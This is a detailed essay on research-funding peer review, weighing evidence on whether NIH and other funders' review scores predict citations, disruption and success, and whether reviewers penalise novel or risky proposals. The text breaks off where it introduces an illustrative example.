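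Disruption is different from novelty. Analysts can measure a paper's novelty from its references on the day it appears, for example by looking for unusual combinations. Disruption depends on what other scientists do afterwards, so a novel paper that nobody builds on isn't disruptive.

The index matches expert judgment fairly well on clear cases. Lin and colleagues reused a survey in which 20 scholars made 190 nominations of papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. The index separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.83. However, the interviewers had given the scholars examples of each kind beforehand, and people asked for nominations tend to choose extreme cases. A funder would also need to compare the less obvious papers that most grants produce.

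Leibel and Bornmann review tests of the disruption index on prize-winning papers, which have given conflicting results. One study of 877 Nobel Prize papers found an average score of 0.10, which put them among the 2% most disruptive papers of their period. Another compared 557 Nobel papers with 557 other papers from the same journals and found almost identical averages, 0.236 and 0.239. A third matched 268 prize-winning papers with others that had nearly the same number of citations. The standard index did not rate the winners as more disruptive, which weakens the case for using it to find breakthroughs that citation counts miss.

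### Problems with the disruption index

Some of the difficulty comes from the formula. Lin and colleagues show that the index mostly measures whether a paper displaces its most-cited reference, which typically receives about 40% of all citations to the paper's references. The median paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, so most scores are very close to zero. An important paper may therefore get a low score because it cites something famous. Leibel and Bornmann describe a paper whose score rose from −0.541 to −0.176 when one highly cited reference was removed from its list.

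The formula can also move scores in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 later papers cite only the new paper and 90 cite both it and its references, for a score of −0.80. If another 100 papers cite only the references, the older work is still in use, but the score rises to −0.40. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) adds that the standard index gives review articles higher disruption scores than they would get in a random network, although they summarise existing research. Later authors probably cite the review instead of the papers it covers.

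Missing data also cause errors, because a paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 97% of the papers with the maximum score in one large database had no recorded references, though most of the original documents contained some. They argue that this error produced the well-known finding that science has become less disruptive since the Second World War. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding, partly because measures that don't use citations also show a decline. Either way, a funder that scored individual grants with the index would first have to check for missing references.

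A study of whether reviewers can pick out breakthroughs would also have to wait years for disruption scores to settle. Leibel and Bornmann describe four papers whose scores were tracked over time, and two of the scores had still not fully settled after 15 years. The length of the wait can even reverse a result. Lin and colleagues report that large teams appear more disruptive than small ones when analysts count five years of citations, but less disruptive when they count more than ten. Li and Agha's most recent grants had only about five years to gather citations, which would be too short for this purpose, especially as novel papers often gain recognition late. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that changes in citation habits affect the scores, so comparing grants from different decades is also risky.

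Researchers have proposed many variants to fix these problems. Leibel and Bornmann favour one that counts a later paper as citing both the original paper and its references only if it cites at least five of those references, so that one famous reference matters less. But they don't think any version is ready for evaluating research. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) argues that the balance of signal and noise in every variant is still largely unknown.

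Hit papers are therefore still the more dependable outcome for testing reviewers, even though some of them are not breakthroughs. Reviewers might look less skilled if they were tested on disruption instead. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that review scores at a leading AI conference had almost no relation to a newer measure of disruptiveness. But those reviewers were judging finished papers rather than proposals, and a sufficiently noisy measure would show no relation even if they had judged well.

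## What would the rejected proposals have produced?

The evidence on NIH scores so far comes only from grants that NIH funded. A funder would also like to know what it lost by rejecting the other proposals, but nobody can count the citations of research that never took place. In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Mark Lindner and Richard Nakamura, of the NIH office that runs most of the review panels, argue that this gap invalidates the usual test of reviewers' forecasts, which correlates funded grants' scores with their later citations.

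The study covered 39,337 applications for new R01 grants from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17.4% of them, and the chance of funding fell steeply as scores got worse.

| Percentile score | Share of applications that NIH funded |
|---|---|
| 0.1–10 | 95–96% |
| 10.1–15 | 86% |
| 15.1–20 | 57% |
| 25.1–30 | about 17% |
| 30.1–35 | about 6% |
| 35.1–40 | about 3% |

As a result, 97% of the funded applications had a percentile of 30 or better. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate the effect of such a narrow range with an old test for military pilots. Scores on the test correlated at 0.64 with success in pilot training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

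The few grants with poor scores are also unusual. About 15% of the funded applications were chosen ahead of others with better scores, and the share ranged from 3% at the institute on aging to 42% at the small center for complementary medicine. Between the 30th and 35th percentiles, staff picked only one application in 16, so the results of those grants are weak evidence of what the other 15 would have produced.

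The project NIH funds often differs from the one the panel reviewed. Approved budgets were smaller and durations shorter than applicants had requested. Applications with worse scores had larger cuts and longer waits between the review meeting and the award. Lindner and Nakamura take this as a sign that staff and applicants were negotiating and fixing the problems reviewers had found, although some cuts may have been made only to save money. The score isn't updated after these fixes, so a poor score looks like a less accurate prediction than it was.

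Lindner and Nakamura were defending their own office's work against unfavorable studies, but their objection also applies to the favorable ones. It weakens some results less than others. Range restriction shrinks a correlation, but it does not bias the slope of a straight line. The average difference in citations between the 5th percentile and the 15th is the same whether or not applications at the 60th are funded. So Li and Agha's finding still holds for the best applications, nearly all of which NIH funded. Funders will also keep negotiating repairs to projects with their applicants, so they arguably need to forecast how a project turns out after those repairs.

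Lindner and Nakamura argue that a proper test would require NIH to fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, prevent anyone from improving them in response to the reviews, and judge them by a better measure than citations alone. NIH would then have to pay for many proposals that reviewers thought were poor.

### Correcting for the missing scores

Without such an experiment, the usual remedy is a formula from personnel selection, where employers have the same problem with applicants they never hired:

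R = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among the funded grants, R is the estimated correlation in the whole pool, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the pool divided by the standard deviation among the funded grants. Percentile scores are spread evenly, so their standard deviation is about 28.9 points across the whole pool and 5.8 within the top 20 percentiles, and u is 5. The reanalysis of Li and Agha's data implies an r of about 0.09, which gives an R of 0.45 ÷ 1.093, or 0.41. With that correlation, scores would explain 17% of the variance in citations across the pool, compared with less than 1% among the funded grants.

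The formula assumes that NIH selects by score alone, that citations are equally scattered at every score, and that they fall along the same straight line from the best application to the worst. The last assumption cannot be right, because the slope has to flatten somewhere. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample had a percentile of 14.2 and 291 citations. If citations dropped by 9.6 for every further percentile point, as they did in the reanalysis, they would reach zero around the 45th percentile, and more than half of all applications would have a negative number of citations.

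The table shows how much this matters by varying only the slope beyond the 20th percentile. Every row has the same correlation of 0.09 within the top 20 percentiles and the same scatter around the line.

| Slope beyond the 20th percentile | Correlation in the whole pool |
|---|---|
| As steep as before | 0.41 |
| Half as steep | 0.24 |
| Flat | 0.05 |

If expected citations do not change with score beyond the 20th percentile, including the four fifths of applications in that range weakens the correlation between scores and citations.

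Li and Agha's curves flatten below the top scores, but the grants between the 20th and 40th percentiles include many of the exceptions that staff picked by hand, so the true slope there is probably steeper than it looks. Scores can carry some information below the cutoff, at least outside grant review. Wang found that among papers an AI conference rejected, those with higher average scores still tended to be cited more.

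NIH panels also give no final score to about half of their applications, so nobody knows how well the panels would have ranked those applications. If the formula covers only the half that gets a score, u is 2.5 and the estimate is 0.22, even assuming a linear relationship. A value between 0.1 and 0.25 seems more plausible than 0.41, but this is a guess about proposals that produced no results.

The correction can also give too low a figure, as the pilots show. If their test scores followed a bell curve, applying the formula to the correlation of 0.18 among the top 13% would give about 0.39, well short of the true 0.64. A likely reason is that most of the best candidates passed training, so the test had few differences in outcome to predict among them. In research, the largest differences in citations seem to be among the best-scored projects.

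### The 2009 stimulus grants

In February 2009, the US Congress passed an economic stimulus act that gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used part of the money to fund applications that panels had reviewed favourably but that had missed the payline. NIH counted 3,869 of these awards in the 2009 budget year, worth $1.41 billion, and another 628 in 2010. The applicants had written their proposals, and in most cases the panels had scored them, without knowing that this money was coming. As a result, outcomes exist for a large group of proposals that NIH would normally have rejected.

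Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, compared these stimulus grants with ordinary grants and concluded that the ordinary ones were better on average. They included only new projects, and only ordinary grants from the same funding announcements as at least one stimulus grant. The citation figures in the table cover projects with at least one published paper, and a top-5% paper is in the top 5% of all papers in their sample.

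| | Ordinary grants | Stimulus grants |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 9,866 | 2,790 |
| Papers per project | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Projects with no papers | 31% | 37% |
| Average citations of the most-cited paper | 24.6 | 19.9 |
| Projects with a top-5% paper | 7% | 4% |
| Share that were R01 grants | 62% | 37% |
| Share ending within two years | 35% | 97% |

The gap between 7% and 4% slightly overstates the reviewers' skill because it mixes projects that answered different announcements. When Park and colleagues compared projects under the same announcement, the gap was 2.2 percentage points, and the most-cited paper from a stimulus grant had about 10% fewer citations than one from an ordinary grant. The difference in the share of projects with no papers was no longer clear. The ordinary group also had more R01s, which were more likely than smaller grants to produce a top-5% paper, but a gap of about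 two points remained after adjusting for that.

A bigger problem is that nearly all the stimulus projects ended within two years, while most of the ordinary ones lasted longer. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison for projects that started between May and September 2009 and found slightly larger gaps, but matching start dates does not correct for the difference in project length.

They then controlled for the length and cost of each project, the number of authors, the investigators' earlier grants and the institution's record, and most of the differences disappeared. Park and colleagues suggest that NIH may have little insight into a project's quality beyond what these simple facts show. That inference is shaky, because they counted authors from the papers that each project went on to publish. A successful project publishes more papers and so has more authors. Controlling for the number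 of authors, which was the strongest predictor in their analysis, therefore removes some of the success that the comparison is supposed to measure.

Citation results varied more among the ordinary grants, which Park and colleagues interpret as evidence that NIH does not avoid risk. But a two-year project has less time to become a large success, so grant length may also explain some of the difference.

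Clancy also points out that Park and colleagues had no scores, so they could not compare grants just above the payline with grants just below it. They compared all the grants above the line, including the top few percentiles, where scores seem to be most informative, with a group entirely below it. He finds it telling that the differences were still modest.

In *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (2015), Danthi, Wu and colleagues studied a smaller group of grants at NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. In 2009 the institute funded 458 new R01s that met its payline and 165 that it could afford only because of the stimulus. The stimulus grants were typically much smaller, at $1.03 million over 3.0 years compared with $1.87 million over 4.9 years. By May 2014 they had produced about six papers each, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary grants. Danthi and colleagues then added up each grant's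 citations, adjusted for the subject, type and year of every paper, and divided the total by the money spent. The median was 2.15 per million dollars for stimulus grants and 2.03 for ordinary ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

This does not show that the two groups were equally good, as Wang notes. If the payline grants were spread evenly up to the 15th percentile and the stimulus grants from there to the 25th, the groups' average scores were about 12 points apart. At Li and Agha's estimate of roughly 2% fewer citations per point, the stimulus grants would have about 20% fewer citations. Judging from the spread of results that Danthi and colleagues report, a study of this size would detect a 20% shortfall slightly less than half the time. The study's margin of error runs from about 17% less impact per dollar for the stimulus grants to about 35% more.

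Considering cost makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Ordinary grants achieved more per project in both, but in the heart, lung and blood data they also cost about 80% more. If larger grants bring diminishing returns, dividing results by cost can hide the per-project advantage.

Park and colleagues did find about 14% fewer citations per dollar for stimulus grants than for ordinary ones, an apparent contradiction, but the difference may be partly or wholly a result of missing costs. They left out the records of continuation funding, through which NIH pays for the later years of a grant. The average cost in their data is only $364,000 for an ordinary project and $326,000 for a stimulus project, far below the amounts in the heart, lung and blood study. They therefore seem to have compared several years of papers with roughly the first year's money, which would make the longer, ordinary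 grants look cheaper than they were.

NIH's ordinary grants probably did somewhat better than the stimulus grants, partly because they had more time and money. A director deciding whether to move the payline from the 15th percentile to the 25th could expect the extra grants to be worth funding. The results don't show how typical rejected proposals would have done, because the stimulus grants went to the best of the rejected ones. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's plan for the stimulus money limited most awards to the 25th percentile, with exceptions up to the 35th for early-career scientists. It also asked for projects that could make significant advances in two years, so proposals were selected on more than their scores.

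### Following the applicants instead

Researchers can also follow rejected applicants, because almost everyone who applies for a grant publishes something within the next few years, whether or not they win it.

*A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) combined 668 applications in the life sciences with 671 in the social sciences, from two funding agencies. In both fields, the winners had better publication and citation records on average than the rejected applicants as a whole. But the most eminent rejected applicants had better citation records than the winners. The winners had more papers than these rejected applicants in the life sciences, but fewer in the social sciences.

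This comparison is lopsided because it sets the best of the rejected applicants against all of the funded ones, so it does not prove that panels overlook the best people. Suppose a funder supports a quarter of its applicants, and an analyst compares them with an equal number of the best performers among the rest. If performance follows a bell curve, the rejected group will outperform the funded one unless the panel's ranking correlates with performance at about 0.6 or more. No study of grant review suggests that panels predict individual performance that well. The result therefore confirms that panels are far from perfect, but it cannot be used to tell a fairly skilled panel from a hopeless one.

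A fairer question is whether panels favour the stronger records among applicants who are all reasonably strong. In *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009) examined this at the Dutch research council for the social sciences. The council separated applicants with above-average records from those with below-average ones, but they found no relation between past performance and winning a grant within the above-average group. This result concerns only applicants' earlier work, and a panel that cares about ideas might reasonably ignore small differences in past citations.

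According to Gallo and Glisson, van den Besselaar and Sandström (2015), in *Early career grants, performance, and careers*, followed 260 applicants for early-career grants from the same Dutch council for eight to ten years. The winners were more likely to have secured academic posts. They also outperformed the rejected applicants overall, but did no better than the best performers among them. If those best performers were identified in hindsight, the second comparison is lopsided in the same way, because it sets all the winners against only the most successful of the rejected applicants.

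A grant may itself help applicants get later posts, since it pays for researchers' time, equipment and staff and looks good on a CV. Studies that follow applicants' careers therefore mix the effect of selection with the effect of funding.

Comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost helps isolate the effect of the money, since the panel thought them almost equally good. *Getting off to a flying start?*, by CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, made this comparison for a grant that sends young researchers abroad. It found no significant difference over the next five years in publications, citations, numbers of co-authors or the chance of giving up publishing. Thijs Bol and colleagues studied another Dutch grant and did find a difference in later funding. Early-career applicants who narrowly missed that grant won half as much funding over the next eight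 years as those who narrowly got it, The Scientist reported, partly because they applied less often.

Winning a grant can change a career considerably without an obvious effect on citations, at least over five years. If that holds more widely, most of the citation gap between all winners and all losers would come from differences that existed before the award. But applicants who narrowly miss funding are strong and may find money elsewhere, and a grant could matter much more to someone with no other source.

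Following projects instead of people avoids some of these problems, though it is much harder. Gallo and Glisson describe a study by Decullier and colleagues (2014) of 481 clinical projects submitted to the French health ministry. Funded projects were much more likely to start. Among projects that started, however, funded and unfunded ones were about equally likely to finish and to publish, and they produced similar numbers of papers. This is unusually direct evidence of what rejected proposals produce, but the unfunded projects that started were not typical either, because somebody had found another way to pay for them or cared enough to do them without the grant.

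Gallo and Glisson's count of the whole literature favours reviewers less than it appears to. Positive results were more common in studies with an unfunded comparison group (31 of 34) than in those without one (10 of 14), but there were only seven negative results in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The count also gives tiny and large effects equal weight, and Gallo and Glisson say that many of the effects were small.

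Some of the reviewed studies also tried to estimate how often panels make the wrong decision. In a 2008 study of molecular biology fellowships, Bornmann and colleagues used the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. By that measure, 26 to 37% of the acceptances and 32 to 48% of the rejections looked like mistakes. If the standard is the median applicant, random selection would get about half of each wrong, so the panels did better than chance, but not by much.

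Gallo and Glisson conclude that reviewers can separate poor proposals from better ones but not good ones from great ones. They note that in several studies reviewers' apparent skill disappeared when analysts left out the weaker unfunded applicants. But leaving out those applicants is a form of range restriction, and half of the studies had fewer than about 830 cases to begin with. Li and Agha's much larger sample suggests that reviewers can tell good proposals from great ones, because citations fell most steeply with worsening scores among the best-scored grants.

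## Do reviewers mark down novel or risky proposals?

Scores can predict citations on average and still be too low for unusual projects. Researchers have found signs of this in an experiment at a medical school, in NIH's renewal decisions and in European grant competitions. The evidence is more consistent for risk than for novelty. It rarely shows whether reviewers were mistaken to give lower scores or were sensibly allowing for projects that were likely to fail.

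Novelty is how far a project departs from existing work, and risk is uncertainty about whether it will succeed. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) give examples of projects that had much more of one than the other. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which contradicted decades of medical opinion. Their idea was novel but easy to test. They found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some. The scientists who raced to make insulin with spliced genes in the late 1970s used existing techniques, but they risked that the protein might not fold properly or that a rival team might finish first.

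### An experiment at a medical school

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150, each by a single author. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and gave each one 15 randomly chosen proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 (best), without knowing who had written it or what anyone else thought of it.

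Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals by how many new combinations of terms they contained, as a share of all possible pairs. A professional librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research, about 12 on average, and a pair counted as new if the two terms had never appeared together on any paper in PubMed. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if six were new, its share would be 9%.

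After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, the estimated score of the most novel proposal was 2.67 points lower than that of the least novel one. This is a large gap, about one standard deviation of all the scores (roughly 2.6 points). It was mostly due to lower scores for the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones tended to score better.

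The size of the penalty depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the gap was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be zero. The team could make the adjustments only for authors at the school, which left 689 scores, or about 50 proposals with about 14 reviewers each. The model adjusted for individual topic keywords, the text and the author, and so many adjustments make estimates from so few proposals unstable. The same model implies that an introductory section adds 1.85 points and that each figure subtracts 1.12, which is hard to believe. Boudreau and colleagues found that adding more controls generally made the penalty larger, and they take this as a sign that hidden differences in quality don't explain it. Even so, the direction of their result is more believable than its size.

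Randomly assigning reviewers to proposals can show whether expertise affects scores, but not whether novelty does, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers who had published on hormone-related disease gave scores 0.37 points lower than those who had not. On a finer measure, which compared the topics of a reviewer's past papers with those of the proposal, the closest reviewers scored about one point lower than the most distant. Since reviewers were assigned at random, closeness to the topic must have caused the harsher scores. The researchers think that specialists notice more flaws, though this may not make their forecasts better.

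Specialists' harsher scoring affects the ranking only if it falls on some proposals more than others, as when some get specialist reviewers and others don't. An unusual proposal on a topic that nobody on the panel knows well could therefore avoid this harshness and regain some of the marks it loses for novelty. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that specialists penalised novelty more than other reviewers did, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

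### Weaknesses, and other people's opinions of them

One possible reason for a penalty is that reviewers pay more attention to what might go wrong than to what might go right. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers, 95% of whom had recently served on NIH panels, to score short summaries of invented proposals. Each reviewer scored one proposal with no weaknesses and another with risky methods, an inexperienced lead scientist, or both.

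Most reviewers scored the second proposal worse than the first: 65% when the lead scientist was the problem, 79% when the methods were, and 88% when both were. Reviewers' ratings of importance and originality also had less influence on the overall score in the flawed proposals. Reviewers marked down parts that had not changed, too, such as the lead scientist when only the methods were risky. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes a similar effect. A personality test that Gallo and Schmaling used as a rough measure of appetite for risk did not predict overall scores, so the penalty doesn't seem to come from a few risk-averse reviewers.

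None of this shows that reviewers are too harsh on risk. The flawed proposals deserved worse scores than the flawless one, and none offered a bigger payoff in return for the extra risk. The summaries also described the risks more concretely than the benefits. In one, the risk was that side effects in the first part of the project could prevent the rest from going ahead, while the benefit was just a "high potential for translational impact". Real proposals may well have the same imbalance, because it is easier to say how an experiment could fail than what a discovery might lead to.

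Reviewers also disagreed more about the flawed proposals. This may be partly because most reviewers gave the flawless proposal nearly the best possible score, which left little room to differ. But disagreement matters on a real panel, where members hear each other's opinions before they vote.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) studied how reviewers respond to other reviewers' scores. In two medical research competitions, 369 reviewers wrote 761 reviews of 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own. Compared with reviewers who saw scores close to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points.

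The study's design may explain some of this difference. Reviewers who had given a proposal one of the best scores could only be shown lower ones, and those who had given one of the worst could only be shown higher ones. Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for middling scores, where reviewers could be shown either. In the simplest version, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider when they compared reviewers who had started from the same score (0.66 and 0.50), and wider still when they compared each reviewer's reactions to different proposals (0.91 and 0.51). Bad opinions probably do influence reviewers more than good ones, but the study's main figures exaggerate the difference.

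Lane and colleagues did not vary how novel the proposals were. Negative opinions would hurt novel proposals more than others only if novel proposals divided reviewers more, and Boudreau and colleagues found no greater spread in the scores of their most novel proposals. The risk of failure is more likely to divide reviewers, since it did increase the spread among Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers.

### When the average is the problem

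A divisive proposal can lose out even if no reviewer has anything against unusual projects. NIH averages its reviewers' scores, and the best possible score is 1, so an enthusiast cannot make up for a sceptic. Suppose a proposal needs an average of 2.0 from three reviewers, and one gives it a 5. The other two would each have to give it 0.5, which the scale does not allow. A rival proposal that all three score 2 would be funded instead.

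Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists agree with NIH's approach of choosing projects by their average review score. They recruited biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants and asked them to rank sets of four real but anonymised projects for funding. Each project came with 30 invented review scores. The researchers valued disagreement among the scores as well as a good average, and would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for one extra unit of variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean).

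For example, suppose five reviewers all give one proposal a 3, and give another 1, 1, 3, 5 and 6. NIH would prefer the first because its average is lower, 3.0 against 3.2. The researchers would subtract 0.4 points from the second for its variance of about 4.2, so they would rank it as if it had scored 2.8, ahead of the first.

Researchers who worked close to a project's topic liked disagreement among reviewers even more, though one might expect specialists to be the most conservative members of a panel. Carson and colleagues applied these specialists' preferences to several sets of review scores and found that, with a tight budget, they would reverse about 10% of funding decisions, compared with about 5% for the preferences of the whole sample. But in a separate experiment, researchers who had to cut their budgets tended to drop the divisive projects, so their preference for disagreement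 may be weakest when money is short.

The experiment shows that a panel's choices can be more cautious than its members would like, which is also the reasoning behind rules that let one reviewer override the rest. But the researchers were not spending real money, and the experiment can't show whether divisive proposals lead to better research.

### What NIH renewed

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether NIH penalizes risky projects when it decides which grants to renew. They studied 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015, where a cycle is the period of funding that follows one competitive review. NIH renewed about 45% of them. They didn't have access to the proposals, so they judged how risky each project was from the papers it had produced, and assumed that a risky project would stay risky if renewed.

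They used four measures of risk. The table compares renewal rates at the two ends of each measure with the rate in between, after adjusting for the scientist, institution, review panel and year. The last column gives the gap between the two ends as a percentage of the rate in between.

| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes: distance between the grant's most- and least-cited papers | +5.1 points | −4.4 points | 20.5% |
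| Disruption: the grant's highest score on the disruption index | +8.9 points | −2.2 points | 24.4% |
| Pivoting: share of keyword pairs new to the scientist | +4.1 points | −2.8 points | 15.2% |
| Standing out: share of keyword pairs that no other grant holder in the same panel used | +2.7 points | −1.3 points | 9.5% |

The study's best evidence is that the measures agree, since each has different faults. The gap is largest for disruption, but most of it comes from an advantage for the least disruptive grants rather than a penalty for the most disruptive. Grants at the very top of the disruption index also did better than those a little below. The measures of disruption and extreme outcomes rely on citations that mostly arrived after NIH had made its decision, so reviewers must have been responding to something else about the projects.

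In the same data, more novel grants were more likely to win renewal, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by the share of a grant's keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. The medical school experiment used a similar measure but found that reviewers penalized novelty. The results may differ because a renewal panel can see that a novel project has already led to published papers, while the medical school's reviewers had only a few pages describing an idea. The experiment also counted only combinations that nobody had ever published, and its reviewers mainly penalized the most novel proposals.

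Azoulay and Greenblatt could observe only funded grants, and they left out those that had produced no papers. Reviewers may have rejected the riskiest projects in NIH's first round of review, and the grants without papers probably include many risky projects that failed and were never renewed. They therefore think the true penalty for risk is larger than their estimates.

That may be right, but other gaps in the data could push the estimates the other way. Some grants may have gone unrenewed because their holders never applied. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that most holders do apply, because laboratories depend on the money. But someone who has moved to a new topic might sensibly apply for a new grant instead of renewing the old one, and would then be counted as penalised for pivoting. Azoulay and Greenblatt claim only that risk is associated with lower renewal rates, not that it caused them.

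### Funders that ask for bold research

If the penalty came only from instructions to be cautious, it should disappear when a funder tells its panels to welcome risk. The European Research Council (ERC) has encouraged "high risk/high gain" proposals since the European Union set it up in 2007. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) studied the ERC's first seven years, when it funded about 4,400 of 43,000 applications. They looked for unusual combinations of references in each applicant's earlier papers.

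Applicants who had published highly novel papers were less likely to win grants. This was true even among those who had written a paper in the most-cited 1% of their field, so a lack of past success doesn't fully explain it. The penalty was larger for early-career applicants. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), also reports a larger penalty for applicants outside the top institutions. Panels may have been more willing to trust an unusual record if the applicant was senior or at a top institution.

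The first version's title refers to "risky" research and the second's to "novel" research, but both versions measured novelty in applicants' past papers. "Novel" is the safer word, because novelty and risk had opposite effects at NIH. Neither version measured the novelty of the proposals themselves, so they can't show how ERC panels treated a novel idea from someone with a conventional record. According to *Funder has not lived up to its aim to back "high risk" proposals* in Science Business, the study suggested that panels with too many applications took short-cuts.

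Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, found a similar pattern in a Swiss funding programme. Scientists with novel records were more likely than others to apply, but they received lower ratings and were less likely to win. Veugelers and colleagues say the programme was meant to promote breakthroughs and collaboration across fields. They also describe a study of French programmes for new research areas, in which scientists with novel records applied more often but were no more likely to succeed.

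*Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) cites a study by Packalen and Bhattacharya (2020) that dated the newest important idea in each of a large number of biomedical papers. Among papers from the early 2010s, NIH had supported a smaller share of those built on very new or very old ideas than of those built on ideas of intermediate age. Papers from the 1990s did not show this pattern. The change could mean that panels had become more cautious, or that scientists with very new ideas had stopped submitting them to NIH.

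Scientists seem to adapt to what they think reviewers want. Early-career applicants who were rejected at the ERC's second stage later published less highly novel work, which Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret as a lesson learned. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. If applicants don't submit their boldest ideas, studies of submitted proposals will miss part of the effect of reviewers' caution.

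### Bias or fair discount?

A project that will probably fail should get a lower score than an equally important one that will probably work. Stephan and Franzoni recommend an approach that could determine how much lower. In its simplest version, a reviewer would estimate the value of a project's main result and the chance of achieving it, and the funder would multiply the two. The values below are invented.

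| Project | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Ambitious | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Long shot | 100 | 5% | 5 |

A reviewer can fairly rank the routine project above the long shot, but ranking it above the ambitious project penalizes risk too heavily, at least if the funder wants the most value for its money. The funder can ignore the risk itself because it supports many projects, and the successes will make up for the failures. The ambitious project's leader has only one laboratory and may be unable to ignore the risk.

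NIH's single overall score makes these cases hard to distinguish. A mediocre score might mean that the reviewer considers the project unimportant, or important but unlikely to work. NIH also asks how likely a project is to be influential, so reviewers who mark down a project that is unlikely to succeed are partly following instructions. They can take this too far. Stephan and Franzoni recall the saying "No crystal, no grant" from when one NIH institute reviewed proposals to work out the structure of proteins. Applicants had to show that they could already do the hardest part of the work.

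Azoulay and Greenblatt tested in two ways whether NIH penalized risk too heavily. They first looked at where the penalty was largest. They argue that a funder should tolerate more risk when it knows little about a project's potential, because an early attempt can reveal whether the topic is worth pursuing. But on most of their measures of risk, new investigators and grants on novel topics faced larger penalties. For novel topics, the penalty was clearly larger on two measures, pivoting and standing out, but the increase on the other two was too small to distinguish from chance.

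This is suggestive, but there is an innocent explanation. A reviewer who knows little about a scientist has to rely more on the results of the last grant. Mixed results may be a real warning about a newcomer but could be a bad spell in the long, successful career of a member of the National Academy of Sciences.

The other test found that, among grants NIH renewed, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often. This would be expected if reviewers held riskier proposals to a higher standard, because the ones that met it should be better on average. Economists use the same logic to look for discrimination. The result held for all four measures, but it reversed for extreme outcomes once Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the output of the earlier grant.

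Risky grants can have a lower renewal rate and better results after renewal even when reviewers hold all grants to the same standard. Suppose reviewers could foresee how many patent citations each grant would produce, and renewed every grant that would reach 100. Three conventional grants would produce 80, 110 and 120 citations, and three risky ones 20, 50 and 300. The reviewers would renew two of the conventional grants and one of the risky ones. The renewed risky grant would get 300 citations, while the renewed conventional ones would average 115. To detect a higher standard for risky grants, a researcher would have to compare grants that only just won renewal, which requires the review scores.

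Those scores would allow a more direct test. If reviewers discount novelty fairly, novel and conventional projects with the same score should do equally well on average. If they discount it too much, the novel ones should do better. The comparison could work even among funded grants, because it does not require knowing what projects with worse scores would have produced. Researchers would need to measure novelty from the original proposals and include grants that produced nothing. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, NIH holds the proposals and their final scores but does not normally release them to outside researchers.

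Errors in the scores could hide a real bias against novel proposals in a comparison of projects with the same scores. If novel proposals are weaker on average, a very good score for one of them is more likely to be due to error. The novel projects would then do slightly worse than conventional ones with the same scores, even if reviewers treated both kinds alike. The choice of outcome also matters, because a group of novel projects could have lower average citations and still produce more hit papers.

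Asking reviewers to estimate a project's value and its probability of success separately would help show whether they are too pessimistic about risky proposals. If reviewers gave a group of projects a 20% chance of success and 40% of them succeeded, the reviewers were too pessimistic, and we could tell this without comparing the projects with conventional ones. Stephan and Franzoni noted in 2023 that no funder had yet tried their approach.

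### The slow start of novel papers

Such a test would also need a long enough follow-up period. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), as summarised by Veugelers and colleagues, found that novel papers had more variable citation counts than others and were more likely to become highly cited eventually, but less likely to be highly cited in the short run. They were also less likely to appear in prestigious journals or to attract citations from their own field.

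An invented pair of papers shows how this can reverse a verdict on the reviewers.

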